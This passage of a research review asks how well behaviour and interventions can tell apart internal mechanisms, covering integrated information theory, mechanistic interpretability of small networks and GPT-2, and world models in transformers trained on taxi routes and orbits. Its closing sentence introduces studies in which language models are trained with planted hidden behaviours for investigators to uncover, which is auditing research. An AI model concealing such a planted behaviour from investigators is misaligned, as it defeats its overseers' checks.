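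When the recurrent network is the true system, trials in which units 3 and 4 start in different states give an average of 0.33 natural-log units of evidence. Trials in which they start in the same state give only 0.016, because the two systems then behave similarly. An equal mix averages 0.17, so an experimenter reaches odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. She would need only about nine if units 3 and 4 started in different states every time. If she records all four units, an equal mix takes about four trials.

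These numbers are small because she has only two candidates to tell apart. Ruling out every mechanism that would make a claim false takes much more data. In simulations of another four-unit network, He and colleagues needed a median of about 39,000 recorded transitions to establish that φ was above 1.004 bits.

The value of φ can also jump when a different cut is selected, because the theory selects the cut with the smallest loss per severed connection but defines φ as that cut's total loss. If all four units of the first network had a reliability of exactly 0.822, φ would be 1.13 bits, but it would drop to about 0.33 bits if one unit were even slightly less reliable. No finite experiment can distinguish exact equality from an arbitrarily small difference. Near such a jump, an experimenter may be able to prove a lower bound on φ but cannot reliably estimate φ itself.

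### Units that nobody records

Recording only part of a system can also leave φ undetermined. He and colleagues consider a recurrent network of five units in which each unit receives input from the other four and the experimenter can record only three. The experimenter knows the starting state but not the fidelity, or reliability, of the two hidden units. Their fidelities could be 0.40 and 0.80, or 0.50 and 0.64. Both pairs multiply to 0.32 and give the same probabilities for every recording of the visible units, however long it lasts. Across pairs with the same product, about a third of the value of φ remains undetermined.

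The symmetry arises because each visible unit depends on the two hidden units only through their combined parity. An error in either hidden unit reverses that parity, and errors in both cancel. The visible units' behaviour therefore depends on the product of the two fidelities, much as the sum box's display depends only on the total of its two numbers.

If the experimenter sets one hidden unit by hand at the first step, that unit can no longer make an error there. The visible units at the second step then depend only on the other hidden unit's fidelity, and the two pairs give different results. The probabilities differ by less than 2 percentage points, so she still has to repeat the experiment many times.

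### What the twins mean for theories of consciousness

He and colleagues conclude that behaviour alone cannot distinguish two implementations, but that other measurements can. Every match they constructed fails at a different delay, or with a different recording or intervention. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a small recurrent system and a table of its outputs, which no input-output test of up to a fixed length can tell apart. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, go further and require that any organisation that might matter for consciousness be detectable in how a system responds to interventions.

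This answers only part of the unfolding argument, whose third premise already makes an exception for measurements of internal workings. An experimenter can find out which network she has by recording unit 2, but she can't find out this way whether either network is conscious. Doerig and colleagues say that the only reason to believe that just the network with φ above zero is conscious would be a prior belief in integrated information theory. The disagreement is therefore mainly about the fourth premise and how it allows brain measurements to be used.

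Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023), in *When philosophical nuance matters*, object that the premises rule out too much, because they would make functionalism untestable too. Functionalists think that mental states depend on the algorithm that connects stimuli to behaviour, and a person and Block's machine can behave alike while using different algorithms. Usher and colleagues propose testing theories on humans first, using brain recordings and first-person experience as well as behaviour. A theory that succeeded with humans would have some support when applied to a feed-forward twin, but the twin's own reports could not confirm it.

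*Falsification and consciousness* (2021) extends the problem to almost all contemporary theories of consciousness. If a theory makes its predictions from data independent of people's reports, someone can replace one system with another that gives the same reports but for which the theory predicts a different experience. Integrated information theory therefore shares this problem with its rivals, but it is still just as hard to test.

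The original critics answered some of these objections in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* (Herzog, Schurger and Doerig, 2022). They argue that if consciousness can vary without changing what people do or say, it has no effect on their reports. Yet integrated information theory takes its axioms from reports of experience, so accepting the theory would undermine the evidence for it. A supporter could reply that human reports depend on recurrent wiring, even if a differently built device could produce the same reports without it.

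Doerig and colleagues also count brain stimulation with electrodes or magnetic pulses as input. A twin can reproduce the effects of any stimulation its builder plans for. *Integrated world modeling theory expanded* (2022) points out that unfolded networks tend to diverge from the originals when someone intervenes on them, so an unplanned pulse might reveal the difference.

The argument's force against recurrent processing theory depends on what "recurrent" means. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) notes that the theory could be about an algorithm or about physical causes. If it is about an algorithm, an ordinary computer running the right one could be conscious whatever its wiring, but if it is about physical causes, the system's physical parts must influence one another in loops.

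### Limits on size

Block's machine would be far too large to build. Suppose the judge uses only 1,000 different words. She can type 1,000ⁿ sequences of n words, and the table needs a reply to each. For 41 words, which take about a minute to type, that is 10¹²³ sequences. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Scott Aaronson cites a cosmological upper limit of roughly 10¹²² bits for any process we could observe. *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition* (2015) concludes that the mind cannot be a lookup table, because people can hold conversations and a table that could do so would not fit in the observable universe.

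This conclusion is sound given the limit on size, but it excludes only mechanisms that store a separate reply for every conversation. A table for adding any two 20-digit numbers would need 10⁴⁰ rows, so a pocket calculator must add them in some other way. It might work out the carries one at a time or many at once, and its size doesn't show which. The limit also doesn't refute Block, who claims only that a machine that stores every reply is possible in principle.

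*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) scores a system's intelligence by dividing the logarithm of the number of inputs it handles by the number of bits it stores. A table with 1,024 entries of ten bits each scores 10/10,240, or about 0.001, and Block's machine scores about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. Someone who sees only a system's replies cannot calculate its score, because she doesn't know how many bits it stores.

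Feed-forward twins are much smaller than lookup tables. *Integrated world modeling theory expanded* suggests that unfolding a network the size of the human brain over even a few hundred milliseconds may take "supra-astronomical resources". The construction by He and colleagues implies that it would take far less, at least in a simple model. If we treat the brain as 86 billion units that update every millisecond, unfolding it over 300 milliseconds takes 301 layers, or about 26 trillion units. Inputs that arrive during that time can go straight to the layer for that moment. The twin would be about 300 times the size of the original, which may make it too large to fit inside a skull but does not make it impossible in principle.

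A limit on size can also reveal a loop. In a feed-forward network, a signal can pass through each unit only once. If each unit takes one step to respond and has no memory of its own, an input to a network of N units has no influence after N steps. If a drinks machine built from such units receives one coin, waits 1,000 steps and then drops a can for the second coin, it must contain either a loop or at least 1,000 units. Someone who knows that the box is too small for 1,000 units can conclude that it contains a loop.

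Size does not distinguish the two noisy systems after two steps, since both have four units. An experimenter who preferred the simpler system would choose the chain, which has three connections to the recurrent network's twelve, even if the recurrent network were the true system. But after four steps, the starting state of any feed-forward network of four such units no longer affects its output, which therefore matches the input half the time. In the recurrent network, the two-step calculation applies twice, so the fidelity is 0.155², or 0.024, and the output matches the input 51.2 per cent of the time. An experimenter who knows that there are only four units could therefore detect the loop from the outputs, with odds of 20 to 1 after about 10,000 trials.

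She still could not conclude that φ is above zero for the four units together. A system in which two units copy each other with probability 0.697, and the other two are set by coin flips and affect nothing, gives the same results after two steps and after four. That system has a loop, but φ for all four units is 0 because cutting off the two random units changes nothing.

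## Explaining how a trained network computes

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a trained neural network computes its answers, usually with full access to its weights and units. They look for a simple algorithm that the network follows and the components that carry out each step. Even with full access, several explanations can pass the same tests.

### Swapping values between two runs

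The interchange intervention is a common test of whether a network implements a given algorithm. The experimenter runs the network on one input, the donor, and records the values of some units. She then runs it on another input, the base, but replaces those units' values with the recorded ones. If the units carry the result of a certain step of the algorithm, the network's output should match the algorithm's output when she makes the same swap at that step.

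Take exclusive-or, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. A network can compute it with two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(A + B), h₂ = ReLU(A + B − 1), output = h₁ − 2h₂.

One algorithm for exclusive-or computes whether either input is 1 and whether both are, then outputs 1 if the first is true and the second is false. We can test whether h₂ represents "both". The base run has A = 1 and B = 0, which gives h₁ = 1, h₂ = 0 and an output of 1. The donor run has both inputs at 1, which gives h₂ = 1. Copying that value into the base run changes the output to 1 − 2 = −1, which we read as 0 because it is below one half. The algorithm also outputs 0 for the base inputs if we change its value for "both" to true.

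Another algorithm computes "A but not B" and "B but not A", and outputs 1 if either is true. It gives the same output as the first algorithm for every input, but the network does not follow it. If the base is A = 0, B = 0 and we swap in the value of "A but not B" from a donor, the algorithm outputs 1 when the donor is A = 1, B = 0, and 0 when the donor is A = 0, B = 1. The network's hidden units have the same values for both donors, so its output is the same for both, whichever units we swap.

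The four possible inputs give 16 pairs of base and donor. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these pairs for which the network and the algorithm produce the same output after the swap. For "both" and h₂, it is 16 out of 16.

### Forty-five thousand explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute exclusive-or. The network was small enough for them to search exhaustively for explanations, which they did in two ways.

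In one search, researchers first looked for circuits, the subsets of a network's units and connections that might perform its computation. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed and kept the 85 that answered every test input correctly. They then went through each circuit layer by layer and tried to read every unit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or". A reading was valid if a cut-off separated the unit's activity when the gate should give 1 from its activity when the gate should give 0. Readings that differed only by swapping the labels 0 and 1 counted as one. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid readings each, or 45,543 in total.

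The other search began with two candidate algorithms. Méloux and colleagues tried to match each intermediate step of the algorithms to every possible set of units, and kept the matches with an interchange intervention accuracy of 1. They found 159 such matches, including some for each algorithm, after excluding any that formed part of a larger match.

Their published list of all 24 readings of one circuit in another exclusive-or network shows part of the reason for these numbers. In some readings, the first hidden layer computes p and q, and the second computes r and s from them.

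| Inputs that are 1 | p: not both | q: neither | r: q, or not p | s: p or q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The output unit could be interpreted as computing "not r" and ignoring s, or as computing "s and not r". These interpretations differ only when r and s are both 0, which no input produces. An interchange intervention could produce this combination by copying the value of s from a run where both inputs are 1 into a run where only one is. However, the search that began with circuits did not require interpretations to pass such tests.

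Different cut-offs also produce different readings. The first unit's activity is lowest when both inputs are 1, higher when one is, and highest when neither is. The unit computes "not both" with a low cut-off and "neither" with a high one, and half of the 24 readings use each cut-off. The total of 45,543 overstates how much the explanations disagree, because many describe the same circuit and differ only in a cut-off or in how a gate would treat values it never receives.

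Méloux and colleagues repeated both searches on networks with two to five units in each hidden layer. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started with circuits and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. The circuit figures are lower bounds because the researchers examined only circuits that left out more than 30 per cent of the network. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit.

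Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues had expected this, since a network with more to do has fewer units to spare. Exclusive-or also has only four possible inputs, which gives an explanation few chances to fail. But when they trained a larger network on a harder task, telling handwritten zeros from ones, they still found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers. Any circuit that works in the earlier layers can continue into each of these, so the whole network has either no working circuit or at least 3,209.

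### The smallest set that carries the answer

An analyst might hope to choose between circuits by taking the smallest. He et al. measured how small a set of components can be and still carry the information a task depends on. They kept the whole network in place, replaced the values of a set of components with values from a donor run, and counted how often the output matched the donor's. They defined circuit size as the number of components in the smallest set that produced a match more than 90 per cent of the time.

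Researchers trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to track whether a sequence of binary digits had contained an odd or even number of 1s so far. In one possible test, a network processes a base sequence, 100, and separately a donor sequence, 110. The researchers replace some units' values in the base run with those from the donor run, and the network then processes three more digits, 010. Without the swap, the network should output "even", because 100 and 010 contain two 1s in total. If the copied units carry the running count, it should output "odd", because 110 and 010 contain three. The base sequence, the donor sequence and the final three digits each have eight possible versions, which gives 512 tests for each set of units.

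All 30 networks answered every ordinary sequence correctly. Ten of them needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

He and colleagues then tested attention heads in GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and in five models of the same architecture that other researchers had trained the same way except for their random starts. A prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". The donor prompt repeats Mary's name instead, so it should continue with "John". The swap replaces the outputs of some heads at the last word with their outputs from the donor prompt. It succeeds if the model then gives the donor's answer a higher probability than the original answer.

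All six models chose the right name at least 98.9 per cent of the time without a swap. GPT-2 Small needed three heads, and the other five models needed two each. Each model has 144 heads, which form 10,296 possible pairs, and in each of those five models exactly one pair was enough. The smallest set can therefore be unique even when many larger sets also work. The pairs were also similar in four of the five models, with one head in layer 8 and the other in layer 10, counting from 0. The heads had different numbers within their layers, but those numbers are arbitrary labels.

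Whether a model needs two heads or three depends on the threshold. GPT-2 Small's best set of three succeeded 90.5 per cent of the time. If the threshold had been 91 per cent, GPT-2 Small would have needed four of the 14 heads that He and colleagues studied most closely, and two of the other models would have needed three. At a threshold of 95 per cent, one model's circuit went from two heads to three and back to two during the second half of its training, while its accuracy never fell below 97 per cent.

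### What it costs to be sure

In these small models, He and colleagues could calculate success rates exactly for a fixed collection of prompts. For larger models, researchers usually test many sets of components on a batch of prompts and report the best result, which favours sets that score well by chance. When the best set actually fell half a percentage point short of the threshold, a set still appeared to meet it 38 per cent of the time with 100 prompts and 16 per cent of the time with 2,000.

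Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, points out another source of false confidence: researchers often watch the score as it comes in and stop when it looks good. A score is also an average over particular inputs and interventions, and a different choice of either gives a different claim. An explanation may do well when the experimenter swaps each of its variables with probability 0.1 and badly when she swaps each with probability 0.5. If she fixes the number of interventions n in advance, then

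n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

is enough to estimate an average score between 0 and 1 to within ε, with at most a probability δ of error. For 95 per cent confidence, this means about 740 interventions for an error of 5 percentage points and about 18,400 for an error of 1 point. If she wants to check the score as she goes, she needs bounds that hold at every moment, which Asiaee also provides.

The certificates used by He and colleagues give a similar guarantee. A certificate is a rule that accepts a false claim at most 5 per cent of the time, however long the experiment runs. They applied certificates to seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters on three tasks: choosing the right name, recalling a country's capital and answering multiple-choice questions. For each model and task, they searched for small sets of heads that were enough for the task and ran a pilot study. They then wrote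 down claims of the form "at most k heads are enough", along with how many interventions they expected each to need for certification, before testing the claims on new prompts.

They certified 220 of the 223 claims they tested, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. The number of interventions fell within the predicted range for 89 per cent of the claims. Models of one family again differed in circuit size. The model with 1.5 billion parameters needed exactly two heads to recall capitals, while those with 0.5 billion and 3 billion needed exactly three. All three models recalled at least 99.9 per cent of the capitals.

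Showing that a small set of heads is enough takes far fewer interventions than showing that no smaller set is. In the model with 0.5 billion parameters, which has 336 heads, a researcher needs only one set of three that works more than 90 per cent of the time to show that such a set exists. If she picks the set in advance and it succeeds 29 times in a row, she can accept that it meets this threshold, because a set with a success rate of 90 per cent or less would do that at most 0.9²⁹, or 4.7 per cent, of the time. The certificate for recalling capitals took 100 interventions because it also had to allow for several candidate sets and for stopping at any time.

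To show that two heads are not enough, a researcher has to rule out all 336 × 335/2 = 56,280 pairs. Each pair takes only two failed tests to rule out, because a pair that works at least 90 per cent of the time would fail twice in a row at most 1 per cent of the time. Testing every pair twice takes 112,560 interventions, and He and colleagues needed 114,148.

Testing more pairs does not increase the risk of wrongly concluding that no pair is enough, because that mistake requires a pair that works to fail its own tests. When a researcher searches for a set that works, however, each useless set is another one that could pass by luck. He and colleagues address this by counting evidence about a set only from the moment the search proposes it, and by requiring more evidence for sets that the search proposes later. There were up to 10²⁶ possible sets, but the amount of evidence needed depended on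 how early the search proposed a good one.

The number of interventions needed also rises steeply as the success rate nears the threshold, because the information distance D* shrinks with the square of the gap between them. In GPT-2 Small, where the best three heads succeeded 90.5 per cent of the time, certifying that three heads were enough typically took about 94,000 interventions. In a model whose best pair of heads succeeded 97.5 per cent of the time, certifying that two were enough took about 390.

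These certificates are strong evidence about which heads carry the answer to the last word of a prompt, but they do not explain how the model computed that answer in earlier layers.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

A network may spread one variable over several units. Suppose two units hold c + d and c − d. Neither unit holds d by itself, but their difference is 2d. An experimenter can therefore convert the two values into their sum and difference, replace the difference with its value from a run on another input, and convert back. The conversion is called an alignment map. This one is linear, and many researchers allow only linear maps because they hypothesize that networks store information linearly.

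The definition of an interchange intervention does not require a linear map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without this restriction a perfect match exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as texts can.
- Different inputs give different hidden states in every layer.
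- In every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
- The algorithm's steps can be matched in order to the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

Because of the second condition, a hidden state identifies the input that produced it, so the map can look up the value that the algorithm's variable would have for that input, much as Block's machine looks up its replies. After a swap, the new combination of values may match no real input. The map can then convert that combination into a hidden state that leads to the output the algorithm requires. As in the theorem on recovering prompts, transformers with random weights almost certainly meet the second condition in exact arithmetic.

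They also tested how easily a computer can learn such maps. They tried to match an algorithm for choosing the right name to language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names appear in the same order both times or in reverse. With a flexible nonlinear map, the interchange intervention accuracy was 100 per cent even for models with random weights. Those models cannot do the task, so in these cases the score cannot be evidence that the model follows the algorithm. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model with 410 million parameters, and their scores rose roughly as the model learned the task.

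In another experiment, a small network had to classify whether two pairs of objects matched, meaning that the objects were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With linear maps, the equality of each pair seemed easy to find in the early layers and hard in the third. Nonlinear maps recovered it almost perfectly in every layer, so the apparent location of the variable depended on the kind of map.

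Sutter and colleagues suggest restricting the maps to linear ones if there is reason to think the network stores the relevant information linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to do so. They also recommend testing maps on unfamiliar inputs. When they trained a map on some names and tested it on others, its accuracy was low, which suggests that the map had learned facts about particular names. A map that still worked with new names would be better evidence.

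Allowing only linear maps is not enough to make an explanation unique. Méloux and colleagues matched each step of an algorithm directly to a set of units, without mixing the units first, and still found 159 perfect matches.

### States the network never visits

An interchange intervention can combine values that never occur together on any real input. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show how this can mislead. In their example, a hidden state consists of four numbers, (a, b, c, d), which feed three units:

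u₁ = ReLU(0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(b − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(a + b − c − d).

The network assigns an input to class A if the three units add up to more than 0, and to class B otherwise. Each class has two possible hidden states. The experimenter wants to turn B into A by adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Hidden state | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
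| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) after the change | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) after the change | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The intervention works both times, but in the first case it works only because of u₃, which is inactive for every real input. The experimenter might then conclude that she has found how the network recognizes class A, when the network never uses that route to do so.

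An intervention can also have effects that show up only later. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class, C, and a signal from elsewhere in the network. The activity of u₃ makes the network choose C when the signal is 0.8, although no signal below 1 would do so without the intervention. An experimenter who tested only weaker signals would not notice this effect. Ruling out such effects would require testing every possible context.

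Grant and colleagues found that several common methods, including interchange interventions with linear maps, push real networks into unusual states. Some of these states are harmless. The difference may not affect later layers, or those layers may depend only on whether a value is positive, not on its exact size.

As precautions, they propose reporting any units that become active only during the intervention, moving the altered state back towards natural ones, and checking the result in different contexts. In the example, the nearest point between the two class A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). All three units are 0 there, so the network no longer chooses A, and the experimenter learns that her success depended on u₃. But the corrected state is not natural either, because it lies halfway between two natural states.

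Another remedy is to penalize unnatural states when training the alignment map. For each swap, Grant and colleagues average the natural states that have the variable values the swap should produce, and train the map to keep the altered state close to that average. In a simulation, this nearly halved a measure of the distance between altered and natural states, while interchange intervention accuracy fell only from 98.1 to 97.7 per cent. The map also worked better on classes it had not been trained on. They have tested the penalty only in simple settings, and it discourages harmless departures from natural states as well as harmful ones, because nobody can reliably tell them apart.

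A limit on unnatural states would also restrict the flexible maps in Sutter and colleagues' theorem. Those maps are one-to-one, and every natural hidden state already represents its own combination of values, so a combination that matches no real input must map to a hidden state that no real input produces.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue against assuming that a network has a single correct division into parts, although researchers often write of "the circuit" for a task. Biologists study the same animal as a set of organs, cells or molecules. They can describe a neuron's firing as a single step or as the activity of many ion channels. On this view, researchers should judge an explanation by how well it helps them understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene, and the best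 choice depends on their goal, such as controlling a network's outputs or detecting deception.

This explains why a description in terms of attention heads need not contradict one in terms of single units. It does not reconcile the explanations of the exclusive-or network, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately held the purpose and level of detail fixed. Their explanations all describe the same behaviour of the same network in terms of logic gates, but contradict each other about which gates the network computes or where.

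Méloux and colleagues leave open whether this matters. They note that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. They also describe a dispute within interpretability, in which one group of researchers warned that interventions can work through dormant pathways and so misrepresent a network's mechanism. Another group replied that the resulting explanations still served their purpose of letting people predict and control the network.

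Méloux and colleagues consider several stricter standards for researchers who want a single explanation. In their experiments, preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one, and they doubt that an explanation should be rejected just because it uses one more unit than a completely different one. Researchers could instead require an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states, with evidence that the parts it leaves out have no effect. They could also require it to pass several different kinds of test. Nobody has shown that any of these standards would leave exactly one explanation.

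Prediction and control can require a choice between explanations. In the exclusive-or circuit, the output unit might compute "not r" or "s and not r". Either reading predicts the original circuit's answers, but an engineer who wants to make the circuit smaller by removing s, so that its value is always 0, needs to know which is correct. The smaller circuit will still work if the output unit computes "not r", but it will always answer 0 if the unit computes "s and not r". The readings differ only when r and s are both 0, which never happens in the original circuit but happens in the smaller one whenever exactly one input is 1.

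## Testing language models with chosen inputs

A researcher can try all four possible inputs to the exclusive-or network, but a language model has too many to try. To measure how much a limited set of chosen inputs reveals, researchers use models for which they already know the right answer, because the model learned from a real street map or because they planted something in it.

### A model trained on taxi routes

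In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues generated routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan. They wrote each route as a starting intersection, a destination and a list of compass directions, such as north or south-west. They trained transformers to predict the next item in the list, but never gave them the street map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

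One model learned from the shortest routes. Another learned from the shortest routes after random changes to street lengths that imitated traffic. A third learned from 91 million random walks through the streets to a destination.

In all three models, the most probable next turn was legal almost 100 per cent of the time. The model trained on shortest routes also found the shortest route for 97 per cent of new start and destination pairs.

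Legal moves can be weak evidence that a program is tracking the board. Vafa and colleagues show this with a game in which players drop disks into seven columns, and a move is legal unless its column is full. If each column holds 1,000 disks, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

The street map is a finite-state machine. Each state is a taxi's current intersection and destination, which gives about 21 million states, and each turn is an input. As with Moore's machines, telling two states apart may take several inputs, so Vafa and colleagues tested the models on whole sequences of turns. They counted a model as accepting a sequence if it gave every turn a probability above 1 per cent.

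Their compression test uses two different routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, so any continuation that is legal after one is legal after the other. The model fails on that pair if the testers find a continuation that it accepts after one route and rejects after the other.

The distinction test uses routes that lead to different states. Suppose a taxi at intersection A or B can only go east, and can then turn north only if it started from A. The sequence "east, north" separates A from B, but "east" alone does not. Recall is the share of separating sequences that the model accepts after the route to A and rejects after the route to B. Precision is the share of the sequences the model treats this way that actually separate A from B.

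| Measure | Shortest routes | Routes with traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable next turn is legal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction, precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction, recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes without detours | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Valid routes, 10 per cent random detours | 0.08 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, 75 per cent random detours | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |

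A perfect map would score 1 on every measure. The first two models' low recall may partly reflect their training, because they give a low probability to legal turns that no shortest route would take. This effect does not explain their low compression scores, since both routes in a pair reach the same place and have the same destination.

To create the detours, Vafa and colleagues replaced some of a model's turns with random legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination. For the model trained on shortest routes, replacing 1 per cent of the turns cut the share of valid routes from 99 to 69 per cent. The model trained on random walks did much better. But when they replaced three-quarters of its turns with the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability, only 51 per cent of its routes were valid.

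Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by that model's routes, adding false streets only when a route could not otherwise fit. This map had streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. To check whether occasional slips could explain this, they randomly mislabelled turns in correct routes at the model's error rate. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model was very far from recovering the street map.

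Some of the trouble came from too little training. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) used the same random walks in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, but trained for six passes through the data instead of one. An ordinary transformer then scored 0.65 on compression, and 85 per cent of its routes were valid with 75 per cent random detours. When they also trained the transformer to predict its own next hidden state, the figures rose to 0.71 and 95 per cent.

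Training a model to predict several turns at once has had mixed results. Teoh and colleagues found that it helped with detours but left compression at 0.64. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) uses the shortest routes instead and reports an improvement in compression.

### The map inside the taxi model

Vafa and colleagues judged the model by its outputs. In the preprint *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the model trained on random walks and found a largely accurate map.

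The researchers computed a pattern for each intersection by averaging the model's internal activity over many visits and subtracting the overall average. They could then read the taxi's position on a new ride by finding the pattern closest to the model's current activity. This worked at least 90 per cent of the time for 99.6 per cent of intersections.

A pattern that reveals the taxi's position might not affect the model's moves, so the researchers also tested what happened when they changed it. They placed the taxi one move from its destination and replaced the pattern for its true position with the pattern for another intersection, from which a different move would reach the destination. In 93 per cent of 200 such tests, the model output the move that was right for the other intersection. It never did so without the change, and it did so 8 per cent of the time when the researchers used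 patterns for random intersections.

The streets were harder to recover. When Beckmann and colleagues added an intersection's pattern and gave the model a legal move, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew the most for 77 per cent of streets and was among the five that grew most for 93 per cent.

They trace the bad routes to errors in tracking the taxi's position on this map. The patterns for more than 4,500 intersections overlap because they share a few hundred dimensions. If the signal for the true position is weak, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger, and the model may then output a turn that is legal only there. The signal was especially weak when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Only 0.1 per cent of positions in training met both conditions, compared with 5.4 per cent in a test like the one Vafa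 and colleagues used to draw their map.

The explanation also shows a gap in the argument from mislabelled routes. Random mislabelling imitates a model that tracks the taxi's location correctly but occasionally outputs the wrong turn, not one that treats one intersection as another.

Beckmann and colleagues then examined 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. In every pair, including the 94 that failed, the correct intersection at the end of both routes could be read from the model's internal activity. The failures arose later, when the continuations took the taxi into situations that were rare in training. When the researchers kept the routes fixed and moved the destination further away, the compression score fell from 0.983 to 0.167, although the starting intersection could still be read almost every time.

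The outputs in the compression test do show that the two routes leave the transformer in different states. They do not show that its map is wrong, because a transformer can draw on every earlier turn in the route as well as on its record of the current intersection.

Strengthening the pattern for the true position after each move raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69 and the share of legal routes in the map-drawing test from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. These gains support the explanation, but a compression score of 0.69 means that many failures remain.

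For the model trained on shortest routes, the internal evidence matches the evidence from its outputs. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 12.7 per cent of intersections from its internal states, although they did find a signal there for the direction of the destination. Only one of the two models contained a good map, even though both chose legal turns almost all the time.

### Adapting a model to a new task

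Asking a new question can also separate mechanisms that make the same predictions. Johannes Kepler predicted the planets' positions from the geometry of their orbits. Isaac Newton's laws give the same orbits and also the force on each planet.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether a trained model has learned a system's true states. The researchers adjust the model's weights on a small set of examples from a new task, then examine its answers to cases it has not seen. The correct answers depend only on the true state, so a model that has learned the states should use them to answer the unseen cases.

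A simple version uses a line of five positions and a model trained on sequences of steps to the left, steps to the right and pauses. For each of 100 random assignments of 0 or 1 to the positions, the testers adapt the model to 100 examples. After each adaptation, the model should give the same answer for two sequences that end at the same position, but its answers should often differ for sequences that end at different positions.

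On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, a transformer scored 0.48 for sequences that ended at the same position and 0.68 for those that ended at different positions. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. Both models had predicted legal steps perfectly in their original task.

Training on millions of Othello games gave the transformer no advantage. It scored 0.70 for sequences of moves that led to the same board and 0.62 for those that led to different boards. A transformer that started from random weights and was trained only on the small new tasks scored 0.71 and 0.84, respectively.

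In the orbit experiment, a transformer with 109 million parameters was trained on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. It learned to predict the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. Vafa and colleagues then adapted it to predict forces. For our own solar system, they gave it the true force at 1 per cent of the points, and it predicted the rest poorly.

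The researchers also adapted the model to predict forces in thousands of other solar systems, then used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One depended on a single mass and ignored the distance. The task was possible, because the program found Newton's law in every sample when it used the predictions of a simpler model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

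This test evaluates a model together with a method of adapting it. If the adapted model fails, the original may still have contained the relevant information in a form that the new training did not use. The test therefore gives more direct evidence of how well a model will transfer to new tasks than of what information it contains.

Vafa and colleagues suggest that the models often group states by which moves are legal next. When they adapted a model to predict the whole Othello board, it often predicted a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the real one. Beckmann and colleagues found a similar grouping inside the taxi model, where intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar patterns. But those patterns were different enough to identify almost every intersection, so a model can group states without merging them.

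Changes in training can also alter what a model learns about orbits. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that transformers can learn Newton's mechanics if their design favours smoothness in space, stability and reliance on the recent past. Transformers given a long record of past positions learned a rule based on the shape of the orbit, like Kepler's, while those given a short record learned one based on forces.

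### Looking for planted behaviours

A street map supplied the correct answers in the taxi experiments. Ordinary conversation has no comparable source of correct answers, so researchers have instead trained language models to behave in a particular way, then asked investigators who haven't been told the behavior to identify it.

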